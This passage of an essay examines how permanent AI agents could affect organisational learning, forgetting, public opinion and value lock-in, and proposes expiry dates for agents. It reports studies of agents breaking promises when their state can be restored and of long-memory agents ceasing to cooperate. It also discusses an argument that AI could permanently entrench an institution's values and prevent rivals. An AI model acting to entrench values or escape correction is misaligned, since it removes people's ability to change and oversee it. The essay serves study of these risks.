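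Turnover also has costs in the model. The average member knows less, and if members learn slowly, many leave before they have learned much, so the code gets worse too. The most comfortable position is permanent membership of an organisation where everyone else comes and goes, so March expected people to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others.

A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that a low level of turnover helps, particularly where members conform quickly. But it found that letting members experiment helps a lot too, which suggests that organisations need not rely on turnover alone. Real employees can see when customers stop buying, and an AI agent could run far more experiments than they could. A permanent agent would fall behind only if it failed to notice changes or to act on them.

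Still, 50 instances of one model that all read the same memory are close to March's worst case, because they start with much the same beliefs and adopt the code almost at once. Upgrading the model may not help much. March pointed out that turnover is far less useful if recruits already resemble the code, as a successor model probably would.

### When skills die with their owner

Knowing that they will leave can also give people a reason to write down what they know. In *Time Without Death*, Canhui Liu (2026) tested how much this matters by simulating simple learning programs that died, reproduced and tried to match a hidden string of binary digits. Each program could store its skill internally or in a shared record of limited size that newcomers could read.

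The experiment compared three ways of replacing a program that died. Its successor could receive an exact copy of its skill, have only the shared record, or start from nothing. When successors started from nothing, the population soon stopped improving. To see how much of the population's skill was in the record, Liu gave the record to a new group of programs that knew nothing else.

| What happens to skill at death | Skill of the average program | Skill of newcomers with only the record |
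|---|---|---|
| Copied to the successor | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Lost, except for what is in the record | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Since the digits are binary, guessing gives 0.50. The copied population was just as skilled as the mortal one, but a newcomer could learn nothing from its record.

This result is partly built into the design. The copied programs had no need to write anything down, so the simulation has them write nothing, and the newcomers' score of 0.50 is what an empty record gives. When Liu let the habit of writing evolve but penalised programs for writing, it rarely evolved, even where death destroyed skills. Newcomers could usually relearn the task within their own lifetimes, so the record was seldom useful enough to outweigh the penalty. As NNSA discovered, people may fail to keep records even when mortality makes them necessary.

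The programs are also much simpler than current AI agents, which already store much of what they learn as text. The test with newcomers is still a good one for organisations to copy, because a record that works well for the agent that wrote it may be useless to others.

### Comparing copies with families

Liu also compared the simulated populations with three human family trees: Chinese elites, about 41,000 titled Europeans, and about 257,000 mathematicians linked to their doctoral advisers instead of their parents.

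| Population | Correlation between one generation's status and the next's | Share of people or programs in the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|
| Programs whose skill is copied | 1.0 | 4% |
| Programs whose skill is lost, except for the record | Within the human range | 97% |
| Chinese elites | 0.55 (Tang dynasty) to 0.08 (Qing dynasty) | 7% |
| European nobility | 0.39 | 1% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 91% |

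The simulation's design largely determines the figures for the programs. An exact copy has its parent's skill by definition, and the analysis treats all newcomers who learn from the shared record as one lineage. Comparisons between the human groups are also rough, because status means offices held for one group and number of students for another, and advisers are better documented than fathers. Liu says only that the match is consistent with the theory.

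In China, status became much less hereditary as examinations replaced birth as the way into office. Even the most hereditary human group passed on far less than copying an AI agent does, because heirs differ from their parents even when families try to prevent it.

### A death that can be undone

Programs have died in simulations for decades, but Liu argues that these deaths differ from human ones because an operator can reverse them by restoring a backup, or avoid them by copying the program elsewhere first. In one experiment, two groups of programs watched others die and learned equally well that leaving a record helps survivors. When leaving a record required a sacrifice, about 95% of the programs facing permanent loss left one for a successor, compared with about 5% of those that would be copied.

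In another experiment, programs played a game in which one chose whether to trust the other with an investment. The investor did so about 95% of the time when promises were final and about 5% of the time when a player could return to an earlier state and break its promise. Liu concludes that an agent whose actions can be reversed can't make a binding commitment.

That conclusion goes too far for agents in the real economy. Restoring an agent's backup does not return money it has paid to someone else, and a court can enforce a contract whatever state the agent is in. The simple programs responded to the game's rewards, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about mortality. But an organisation's staff may face the same incentive. If they can bring back a retired agent whenever they have a question, they have less reason to check that its notes make sense without it.

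### Forgetting as mercy

Some of what organisations forget is better lost. The law limits how long the past can count against people. In England, a creditor generally has six years to sue over an unpaid debt. Prosecutors in the United States have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, though not for murder. These limitation periods exist partly because evidence decays and witnesses die, and partly because people should be able to live without fear of old claims.

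If AI agents kept complete records, the first reason would weaken but the second would not. An agent that had recorded a meeting could report it as accurately after 40 years as after one, and victims of old crimes could reasonably ask for longer periods.

Other laws restrict the use of records that still exist. Many British convictions become "spent" after a set time without another offence, and the person then need not tell most employers about them. Pennsylvania and several other US states seal some old criminal records automatically, and American credit reports generally have to leave out bankruptcies after ten years. These laws work better because people also forget, and because the neighbours and clerks who knew about a case eventually move away, retire or die. An employer's AI agent that read about the case when it was in the news could still have the details 30 years later.

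Feuds and favours usually have no legal time limit, so ending them depends even more on people leaving. A supplier that once let down a purchasing manager may get another chance when she retires. Her replacement also owes nothing to the supplier who always took her to lunch. Departures don't end every feud, since families in a blood feud inherit the quarrel. They can also do harm by ending trust that two negotiators have built over many years.

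An agent with a complete memory could preserve both trust and grudges. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests which is more likely by having copies of seven AI models play games of cooperation for up to 500 rounds. In the best known of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

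With no memory, the players usually betrayed each other in some of the games. Most cooperated more when they could see two past rounds. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. With GPT-OSS-20B, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% when the players could see two rounds to 21% when they could see 80. One betrayal led to another, and the players could still see both many rounds later.

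Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long one full of cooperation, so the length of the record was not the main problem. Training one of the models on examples of reasoning about the future also made it much more cooperative. In the other ten combinations, players cooperated at least 95% of the time however much of the history they could see. The models are fairly small and the games artificial, so the results don't show that every agent with a long memory will bear grudges, but they do suggest that someone should check before an agent spends decades dealing with the same suppliers.

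### How agents' memories fail

Current agents' memories are far from perfect. Typically, software saves notes as text, searches them for anything relevant to the current task and gives the results to the model. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) observes that most of these systems are designed more for writing and reading notes than for removing them. Outdated notes therefore accumulate, and a search can still find them because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated note can still be relevant.

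*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 situations to test whether AI systems notice such changes. In one example, a user says he cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that remembers both remarks should not suggest cycling that week, even though he never said he had stopped. The best system tested scored only 55.2%. Systems often found the newer information but failed to act on it.

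Other tests found similar problems. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the correct, most recent fact in 55 hard cases but ignored it in 25 of them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that agents generally used their memories less reliably when these covered three months instead of a week, and even three months is very short compared with a human career.

Agents can also damage useful memories by rewriting them. Many agents turn their experiences into general lessons and revise them after each new task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles that it could already solve without any memory. After repeatedly rewriting its lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, it could solve only about half of them.

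In a longer test, four models worked through 400 steps of a similar task and managed their own memories.

| Model | Score without memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then got worse, and two ended up below where they had started. The rewriting dropped details and turned narrow lessons into rules that were too general. In a related test, agents that could keep their original records did about twice as well as agents that had to summarise everything.

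These failures would make an agent less useful without making it more merciful. Its summary of a customer might lose the reason for a late payment but keep the word "unreliable". The failures also make it less likely that a permanent agent could keep up with a changing world just by observing it. Newer models may well do better, but a more reliable memory would make the problem of mercy harder.

### Deleting on a schedule

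Organisations could imitate some human forgetting by deleting each kind of record after a set time, which should depend on what the record is about. Factory measurements can be valuable for a century, as those from Rocky Flats may be. A note that a junior employee once lost his temper probably isn't worth keeping for five years. Some records, such as those of a surgeon's past mistakes, fall between these cases because they concern both the surgeon's reputation and patients' safety.

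Deleting the original note leaves behind any conclusions already drawn from it. Suppose a landlord's agent reads about a tenant's conviction, gives him a low score for reliability and passes the score to an insurer's agent. If a court later seals the conviction, both agents still have the score. *PACMI* proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that software can find everything affected when one of them becomes invalid. It was designed for outdated facts, but a sealed record poses much the same problem. The method would not reach a copy held by another company or a model trained on the records.

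*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) warns that deleting memories too early may remove context that an agent needs, and recommends making deletions reversible where possible. But a deletion that the agent can reverse offers little mercy, because the agent can recover what it was supposed to forget. A compromise would be to move old records into an archive that the agent can't open, and to require a court or an independent official to approve access. Investigators could then still request the records, which would make it harder to use deletion to destroy evidence.

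### Starting again from the written record

An organisation could also regularly start a fresh instance that reads only the official record and none of the old agent's private notes. This would stop unrecorded grudges and favours from carrying over. It would also repeat the newcomer test from *Time Without Death* on real work.

The best time to test whether a newcomer can work from the written instructions is while the old agent is still running. If engineers had asked a newcomer to make Fogbank from the written instructions before the original plant closed, they could have compared the two products and might have discovered that the impurity mattered. An organisation has only a few years to run such tests with a human expert, but it could run one every year with an AI agent, as long as the old agent didn't help until the newcomer had finished.

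However, starting fresh does not guarantee new ideas. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), AI models ran a simulated company through nine periods between 1990 and 2040, with a shared file of lessons called the Playbook. In one run, about 45 separate instances of Claude Opus 5.5 each started with only the shared files. The company changed its business in every new period but kept choosing products close to what it already had. In 1996, one memo proposed ranking web pages by what people clicked on, but the board chose to build a system for exchanging business documents.

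In two other runs, a single continuous session played every role, and the company changed its business just as often. The exception was a company whose Playbook contained only testing procedures. It changed its business in three of eight transitions and spent 50 simulated years on pilot projects without building a product. The contents of the record may therefore matter more than whether the reader is new. But that company also had an unusually strict internal critic, and the models in the later runs had probably seen the first run's results. The models also knew how the real history had turned out, so these four runs are only suggestive.

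*Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes a similar danger in the written instructions that companies give to coding agents. These instructions record what has worked before, so agents may keep getting better at a method that was never the best. The record should therefore include failed attempts and the reasons for past decisions, so a newcomer can tell when a reason no longer applies.

### Using different models

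A new instance of the same model is likely to repeat many of the old one's mistakes. An organisation could get more of the variety that March's newcomers provided by using models from several companies and replacing them at different times. Models from different companies are still alike in many ways, so people from outside the organisation would probably add further variety.

The organisation would also have to keep the agents from conforming too quickly. In March's simulations, a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, and the fast learners benefited most from it. A company could get a similar effect by denying one agent in ten access to the shared memory for its first few months and comparing its decisions with the others'.

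Those agents would often do worse without the shared memory, because most of what it contains is useful. A manager who judged each agent by its own results would soon connect them to the memory or switch them off. To keep them, the company would have to count the errors they helped it find in the memory, some of which might not be discovered for years.

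## Public opinion and the replacement of generations

Each year some of a country's adults die and a new group of teenagers comes of age. The two groups grew up decades apart and often disagree, so average opinion can shift through this cohort replacement as well as through people changing their minds. The more a society relies on cohort replacement to change its opinions, the more it could stagnate if many of the voices people listen to never left.

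### Ryder's stagnant pond

The demographer Norman Ryder gave the classic account of generational replacement, which he called demographic metabolism, in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985). He thought that a steady supply of new people makes up for adults' limited ability to change. People born around the same time resemble one another because they had similar schooling, influenced each other as friends and lived through the same events while young. Ryder wrote that a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond" (quoted in Striessnig and Lutz, *Demographic Metabolism at Work*, 2016).

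In *The Problem of Generations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1928) asked readers to imagine one generation living for ever with none to follow it. Its members would keep everything they had learned, but nobody would come to the culture for the first time, as young people do. Mannheim called this first encounter "fresh contact". Emigrants and people who move from the country to the town experience a weaker form of fresh contact. Mannheim thought that immortals could do without new generations only if they had extraordinarily flexible minds, and that they "would have to learn to forget".

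Ryder warned that the changes the young bring may not be beneficial, and Mannheim pointed out that some German student associations of his day were less progressive than elderly liberals.

Lutz has also questioned Ryder's comparison of a society of immortals to a stagnant pond. He argues that such a society could still change if people kept learning throughout their lives. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how often adults change their minds.

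### How fast replacement moves opinion

Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and the same number come of age. If 30% of those leaving and 70% of those arriving hold a certain view, support for it rises each year by

0.02 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

Opinions can also be weighted by influence instead of counted equally. If half of all influence belongs to participants that never leave, such as AI agents that write, advise and teach, only 1% of influence passes to new people each year, and support rises by 0.4 percentage points a year. In the table, 30% of people and 30% of the permanent participants hold the view at the start.

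| Years later | Support if everyone eventually leaves | Support if half of all influence is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 25 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 70% | 50% |

The permanent voices slow the change and also limit its total size. After 50 years all the original people are gone, but support is only 50% and will rise no further unless the permanent voices or later generations change. Nobody knows how to measure influence this precisely, and the figure of one half is only an illustration.

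Even without long-lasting AI agents, generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. Rosenfeld points out in *Moving a Mountain* that it has to wait for older generations to age and die.

### How often adults change their minds

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting changes in 183 opinions and habits. They used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, in which the same people gave three interviews, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

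People often answer a survey question differently when asked it again, but many of these changes are mistakes or passing moods. To distinguish them from lasting changes, Kiley and Vaisey tested whether people's second answers predicted their third answers better than their first answers did. The second answers should predict better if people change their minds for good, and only equally well if people waver around a settled opinion.

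One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they had all been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

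Most of the other questions gave similar results, and about 40% of them showed no sign of lasting change. On some, including whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, only those under about 30 made lasting changes. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that sociologists have since come to agree that most attitudes change slowly in adulthood.

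If just 1% of adults changed their minds in the same direction every two years, opinion would still move by half a point a year, not far below the 0.8 points from replacement in the example. But people change their minds in both directions, so many of these changes cancel out.

The replacement of generations can change public opinion even when views within each generation stay nearly the same. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*. The figure was 55% among people born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, only about a quarter of all Americans wanted a ban, yet views within each of these birth groups had hardly changed.

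Literature also changes partly through the replacement of generations. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. An author's year of birth explained 54.7% of the variation linked to time better than the year of publication did. Authors changed how they wrote during their careers, but much less as they got older.

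### When people did change their minds

Opposition to same-sex relations in the United States barely changed between 1972 and 1990. It then fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years, with a slight rise since 2020, according to Downey, in *Sexual morality*. With 2% of adults replaced each year, replacement alone could have caused a fall that fast only if the rates of opposition among those leaving the adult population and those entering it had differed by about 80 points. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, also concluded that opinion had changed too quickly for generational replacement to be the only cause.

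Sociologists can estimate how much each process contributed by fitting a simple equation to many years of surveys:

support = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The change from people altering their views is b times the number of years between two surveys, and the change from replacement is c times the rise in the average birth year. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that in earlier studies of this kind, people altering their views mattered much more than replacement. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed only about a third of the change in attitudes toward same-sex marriage to replacement.

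Several things happened at once to change people's minds about same-sex marriage. Campaigners and the media increasingly presented it as a matter of equal rights instead of religious morality. Far more people learned that a friend, relative or colleague was gay. Some states then legalised same-sex marriage, which seems to have made opinion there more favourable.

Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change on all six of their questions about gay rights. Support for legalising marijuana rose considerably in the same years, but mainly because of cohort replacement. Opinion in an immortal population would therefore still change, but it might do so only on issues that attract unusual attention or affect people its members know, and an AI agent has no relatives whose coming out could change its views.

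### Influence without a vote

AI agents can affect elections without voting in them. In the worked example, if teenagers took half of their opinion on the question from AI tutors, and only 30% of the tutors supported the view, 50% of teenagers would hold it when they became voters, instead of 70%. Support among voters would then rise by 0.4 points a year instead of 0.8, which is the same slowdown as before, but now in actual votes.

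Dead authors already influence young people through their books, but readers can't get replies to their objections, and each new generation of teachers decides which old books to assign. An AI tutor can keep responding to a student's objections and apply views from its training to later events.

A chatbot that keeps learning from its users might also slow change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a chatbot learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. This makes the users more confident, and the chatbot then learns from that confidence.

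In the mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps receiving new evidence and combines it with the adviser's estimate. The adviser trusts each user to the degree λ₁, and each user trusts the adviser to the degree λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The users mistakenly treat the adviser's estimate as independent, although it is partly based on their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

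The group eventually finds the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but becomes certain of something false if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause this. New evidence adds to the group's confidence at a steady rate, whereas the loop multiplies that confidence, so later evidence matters less and less.

That condition looks easy to meet because it assumes that every extra user makes the adviser more confident. If the adviser instead gave each user an equal share of one person's weight, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the loop would run away only if people trusted the adviser more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

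They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played members of the public with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy played an expert who summarised those opinions and passed the summary back. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The researchers had told the copies how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so real people may behave quite differently.

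The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version, though other measures gave unclear results for one switch. Among the heaviest users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions on variety were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

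The researchers call this early evidence, because something else may have changed around the same dates. People may also discuss fewer ideas with a chatbot without believing fewer of them.

### Do a model's values stay fixed?

Most chatbots give fairly consistent political judgments over a few weeks. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked several chatbots the same political questions. Over 25 days, the scores that Gemini and three versions of Claude gave to presidential actions moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any one day, these models mostly differed from the others by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The exception was Mistral, whose scores moved by about a full point over the same period, mostly because of one change to its system.

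Models also seem hard to sway in conversation. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which AI models played people with assigned values. Few of the characters' values shifted as they talked, and fewer than 2% did when GPT-4o played the characters. The models may only have been following their instructions, but an agent in a permanent role would also have instructions.

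New releases can bring clearer changes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and found that Grok 4.3 had stopped adapting its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. The change hardly showed in the average answer if refusals were counted as neutral, and outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had intended it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered over successive releases.

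Some changes happen without a new release. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's moral judgments halved in seven weeks, although the model's name and version stayed the same and the provider announced nothing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider could update the model behind the name the researchers used, so they may have tested two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument* also warns that studies like these do not state how small a change they can reliably detect.

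AI voices are therefore unlikely to be as fixed as those in the worked example. When young voters replace old ones, opinion moves gradually and reflects what the young have lived through. A new model, by contrast, can reach all its users on the same day, and its values depend on its maker's decisions and on accidents of training. The result could be long periods of little change, interrupted by sudden shifts that did not come from public debate.

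### How someone could keep values fixed

The changes between today's models come partly from companies trying to improve them. An institution that wanted its values never to change could try much harder to prevent it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would eventually make this possible for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has four main steps:

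1. Software can copy digital values without error. If a system stores three copies of each digit and each has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that two of the three fail together is about three in a trillion. Keeping copies in many places protects them from local disasters.
2. AI agents need not age or die, and could do all the work that keeps the institution going. It would not have to recruit people with ambitions of their own.
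3. An agent's values might still drift as it learns. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy that has the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate the decision, or take a majority vote to cancel out random drift.
4. If the institution had no military or economic rival, it could prevent anyone from building one.

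The argument assumes that AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that its developers could reliably give it chosen goals, which nobody can yet do. The strongest version also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that all this is feasible but leave open how likely it is.

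The fresh copy may be the weakest part of the plan, because it has to learn enough about a new situation to judge it, and what it learns could change its values. The institution could forbid its agents to think about certain questions, but at the extreme this would stop progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had described immortal AI agents with unchanging values. Hanson replied that immortality is "far from sufficient" to produce stable values or a takeover of the world. Companies have no natural lifespan, but they still decay. He thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios might be enough, in which a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen.

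Values can also change through reasoning. A government that condemned all killing but praised its soldiers might eventually have to give up one of these views or find a principle that explained both. An immortal ruler would have more time than a mortal one to notice such contradictions.

Hanson is right that immortal agents can still change. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also rely on error correction, fresh copies and the absence of rivals, so his reply is weaker against their argument. He also accepts that immortality could slow innovation and economic growth. Values that take three centuries to change instead of one are not locked in, but several generations would still have to live with them.

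### Stability can protect rights

Some values are worth keeping. Few people want each generation to decide afresh whether slavery should be legal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that humane values and liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. They think AI could preserve, among other values, the principle that people should make major decisions democratically.

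Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves ordinary policy to voters. Similarly, an AI system would help later generations change other things if it protected free elections and the right to dissent, but not if it protected a particular tax rate or religion.

The distinction isn't always clear, because people disagree about what counts as a basic right. Many societies once believed that arrangements which now look unjust were permanent moral truths. If a society made its list of protected rights unchangeable in 2026, the list would probably contain some mistakes.

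### Does living longer take the future from the young?

The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that each generation used to accept that it would die and leave the world to descendants it could not fully imagine or control. On this view, wanting to escape death amounts to wanting to "strangle posterity" by keeping the future for oneself. *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues more mildly that a society's hope, boldness and openness depend on continual renewal by the young.

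Opponents reply that wanting to live is different from wanting to stay in charge. They cite civil rights and same-sex marriage as issues on which living people changed their minds. They also suggest that old people may be set in their ways because their brains are ageing, which medicine might treat, or because they have too little time left to benefit from new ideas. Someone who expected to live another 200 years would have more reason to explore them.

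Kiley and Vaisey's results give some reason to doubt that people would keep changing their opinions if they stayed healthy and expected to live much longer. Many opinions settle before 30, when the brain is healthy and people can expect another half-century of life. But nobody has observed people who expect to live for centuries.

The effect of longer lives on opinion also depends on births. In the worked example, if nobody died but the same number of teenagers came of age each year, the adult population would double in 50 years, and 50% would hold the new view instead of 70%. The young would still change society, but more slowly. They would find it harder to outnumber AI agents, because a company can run more instances as the number of people grows.

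A person can therefore consistently want to live for 300 years and want the young to have their turn. The objection applies better to people who want to keep their offices and fortunes for as long as they live, or to give an AI agent permanent instructions.

### Keeping opinion open to change

Companies could regularly retrain models on current opinion. If the permanent voices in the worked example were updated to match the public's views every two years, they would never be more than 1.6 points behind. But if many people had formed their views with a chatbot's help, retraining on those views would add to the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. Developers could reduce this risk by surveying some people who rarely use chatbots and giving less weight to opinions that users adopted after talking to the model.

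Models also shouldn't follow the public on everything. If most people turned against a religious minority, a model advising officials should not help persecute it. Retraining suits questions on which a free society expects opinion to vary, such as how much to spend on pensions or what makes a good novel.

Another option is to let people choose among models with different values. The political study of chatbots suggests that this choice already exists to some extent, since most models differed more from one another than they changed in 25 days. But two settings of Claude Opus differed by only 0.38 points, so a choice between one company's products may offer little variety. People may also pick whichever model agrees with them. Qiu and colleagues point out that fitting a model to each user would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A school could avoid this by having pupils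 ask models from several companies the same question and discuss why the answers differ.

Governments could also reserve some decisions for living people, including votes, jury verdicts, constitutional amendments and the choice of what schools teach. This would keep AI agents from casting the deciding vote, but people could still arrive with opinions they got from one. Courts have a similar problem with newspapers and the internet, so they tell jurors not to research a case themselves. An assembly of citizens chosen by lot could meet without AI for its first few days, record its members' opinions, and only then consult several models. It could also reserve seats for people who have just reached voting age, whose opinions are the least settled.

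By then, though, many of them might have spent more than ten years with an AI tutor. Schools could keep some lessons on history, politics and ethics for discussion between pupils and a human teacher, even if the tutor produced better exam results.

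## Fixed terms and expiry dates for AI agents

Fixed terms for journal editors, taxes every 30 years, compulsory handovers and deletion schedules all replace the unpredictable date of a death with a chosen date. The most general remedy is to give the AI agent an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar expiry date for laws in 1789 and calculated it from a table of human deaths.

### Jefferson's 19 years

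Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it without owning it. He argued that a generation could run up debts and pass laws for itself, but had no right to bind later generations.

To work out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagined people who all turned 21 on the same day and all died 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real people die a few at a time, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults who had agreed to something would be dead. He took a table of 23,994 deaths by the French naturalist Buffon and calculated the population that would result from that many births every year. It would include 348,417 people aged 21 or over, half of whom would be dead within 18 years and eight months.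 He rounded this up to 19 years. He argued that every national debt, law and constitution should lapse after that time, and so should permanent gifts of land to churches and hospitals.

Jefferson expected the objection that a new generation can always repeal an old law. He replied that repeal takes an organised majority and that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct it. He therefore considered a law with a time limit "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

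Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* in February 1790 that the idea was a great one but probably unworkable. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and money borrowed to repel an invasion also benefits people who are not yet born. A constitution that ended every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might have no government if people didn't agree on a replacement in time. He also worried that property that depended on the expiring laws would lose value as the date approached, and that people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. The obstacles that Jefferson saw to repeal would apply to renewal too. Madison preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object.

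Jefferson and Madison both expected inertia to settle many questions, but they disagreed about whether an old law should lapse or stay in force when nobody acted. Jefferson wanted it to lapse. The owners of an AI agent face the same choice when they decide whether its term ends or continues by default. Jefferson's method for setting the length of a term depends on when half of a group will have died, so if agents don't die, somebody has to choose the length another way.

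### What end dates have done to laws

Legislators often write end dates, or sunset clauses, into laws, and they often renew those laws routinely. Britain's income tax expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament has not let it lapse since 1842. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, about three dozen American states adopted laws that would close government agencies unless legislators voted to keep them. Roughly a dozen later dropped or suspended the reviews these laws required, which took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

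Some laws with end dates do expire. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and the last temporary powers linked to the Patriot Act lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. Repealing either would have needed a majority in both houses, so these cases support Jefferson's argument.

A recent American example also supports Madison. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, and that protection was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress acted. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) advised companies to watch the date, because expiry could change the risk of reporting software flaws. Such uncertainty affects behaviour even if the legislature eventually renews the law.

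The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and put their life expectancy at about 19 years. By coincidence, that is about as long as Jefferson wanted constitutions to last, though hardly any of them have an end date. Many ended in coups, wars or revolutions. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer, so gradual change may be a better substitute for expiry than Jefferson thought.

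Fourteen American states have a compromise between the two men's positions. Their constitutions require a vote at fixed intervals, often every 20 years, on whether to call a convention to revise them. If voters refuse, as New Yorkers did in 1997 and 2017, the old constitution stays in force, so the vote doesn't risk leaving the state without a government.

Fixed terms do little to limit an agent's tenure if renewal is routine. If a term lasts T years and reviewers refuse to renew it with probability q each time, the agent stays for T/q years on average. With five-year terms, that is 20 years if the chance of refusal is 25%, and 250 years if it is 2%. Shorter terms help only if reviewers remain as willing to refuse, and people who review the same agent every year may soon stop reading its file.

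### How websites prove who they are

Internet security has relied on expiry for decades. A website's certificate is a file in which a recognised issuer confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a web address. Browsers check the certificate before opening a secure connection and warn the user if it has expired.

The first common rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days, and that April the industry body that sets the rules voted to reduce it in three more steps. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported it. Helme, in *shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

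| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that the first reduction in certificate lifetimes is in force. Some issuers are moving faster than the rules require. Let's Encrypt offers six-day certificates and will limit all its certificates to 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

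Issuers can also revoke a certificate early, for instance if someone steals its key. But somebody has to notice the problem, the issuer has to act, and the revocation notice has to reach each visitor's browser. Any of these steps can fail, and the CA/Browser Forum found that issuers do not always revoke certificates on time even when the rules clearly require it. Expiry needs none of these steps, because the browser only has to compare the certificate's date with its clock. The forum calls expiry "incredibly reliable" by comparison. Jefferson's argument about repeal applies here too, and engineers can check it.

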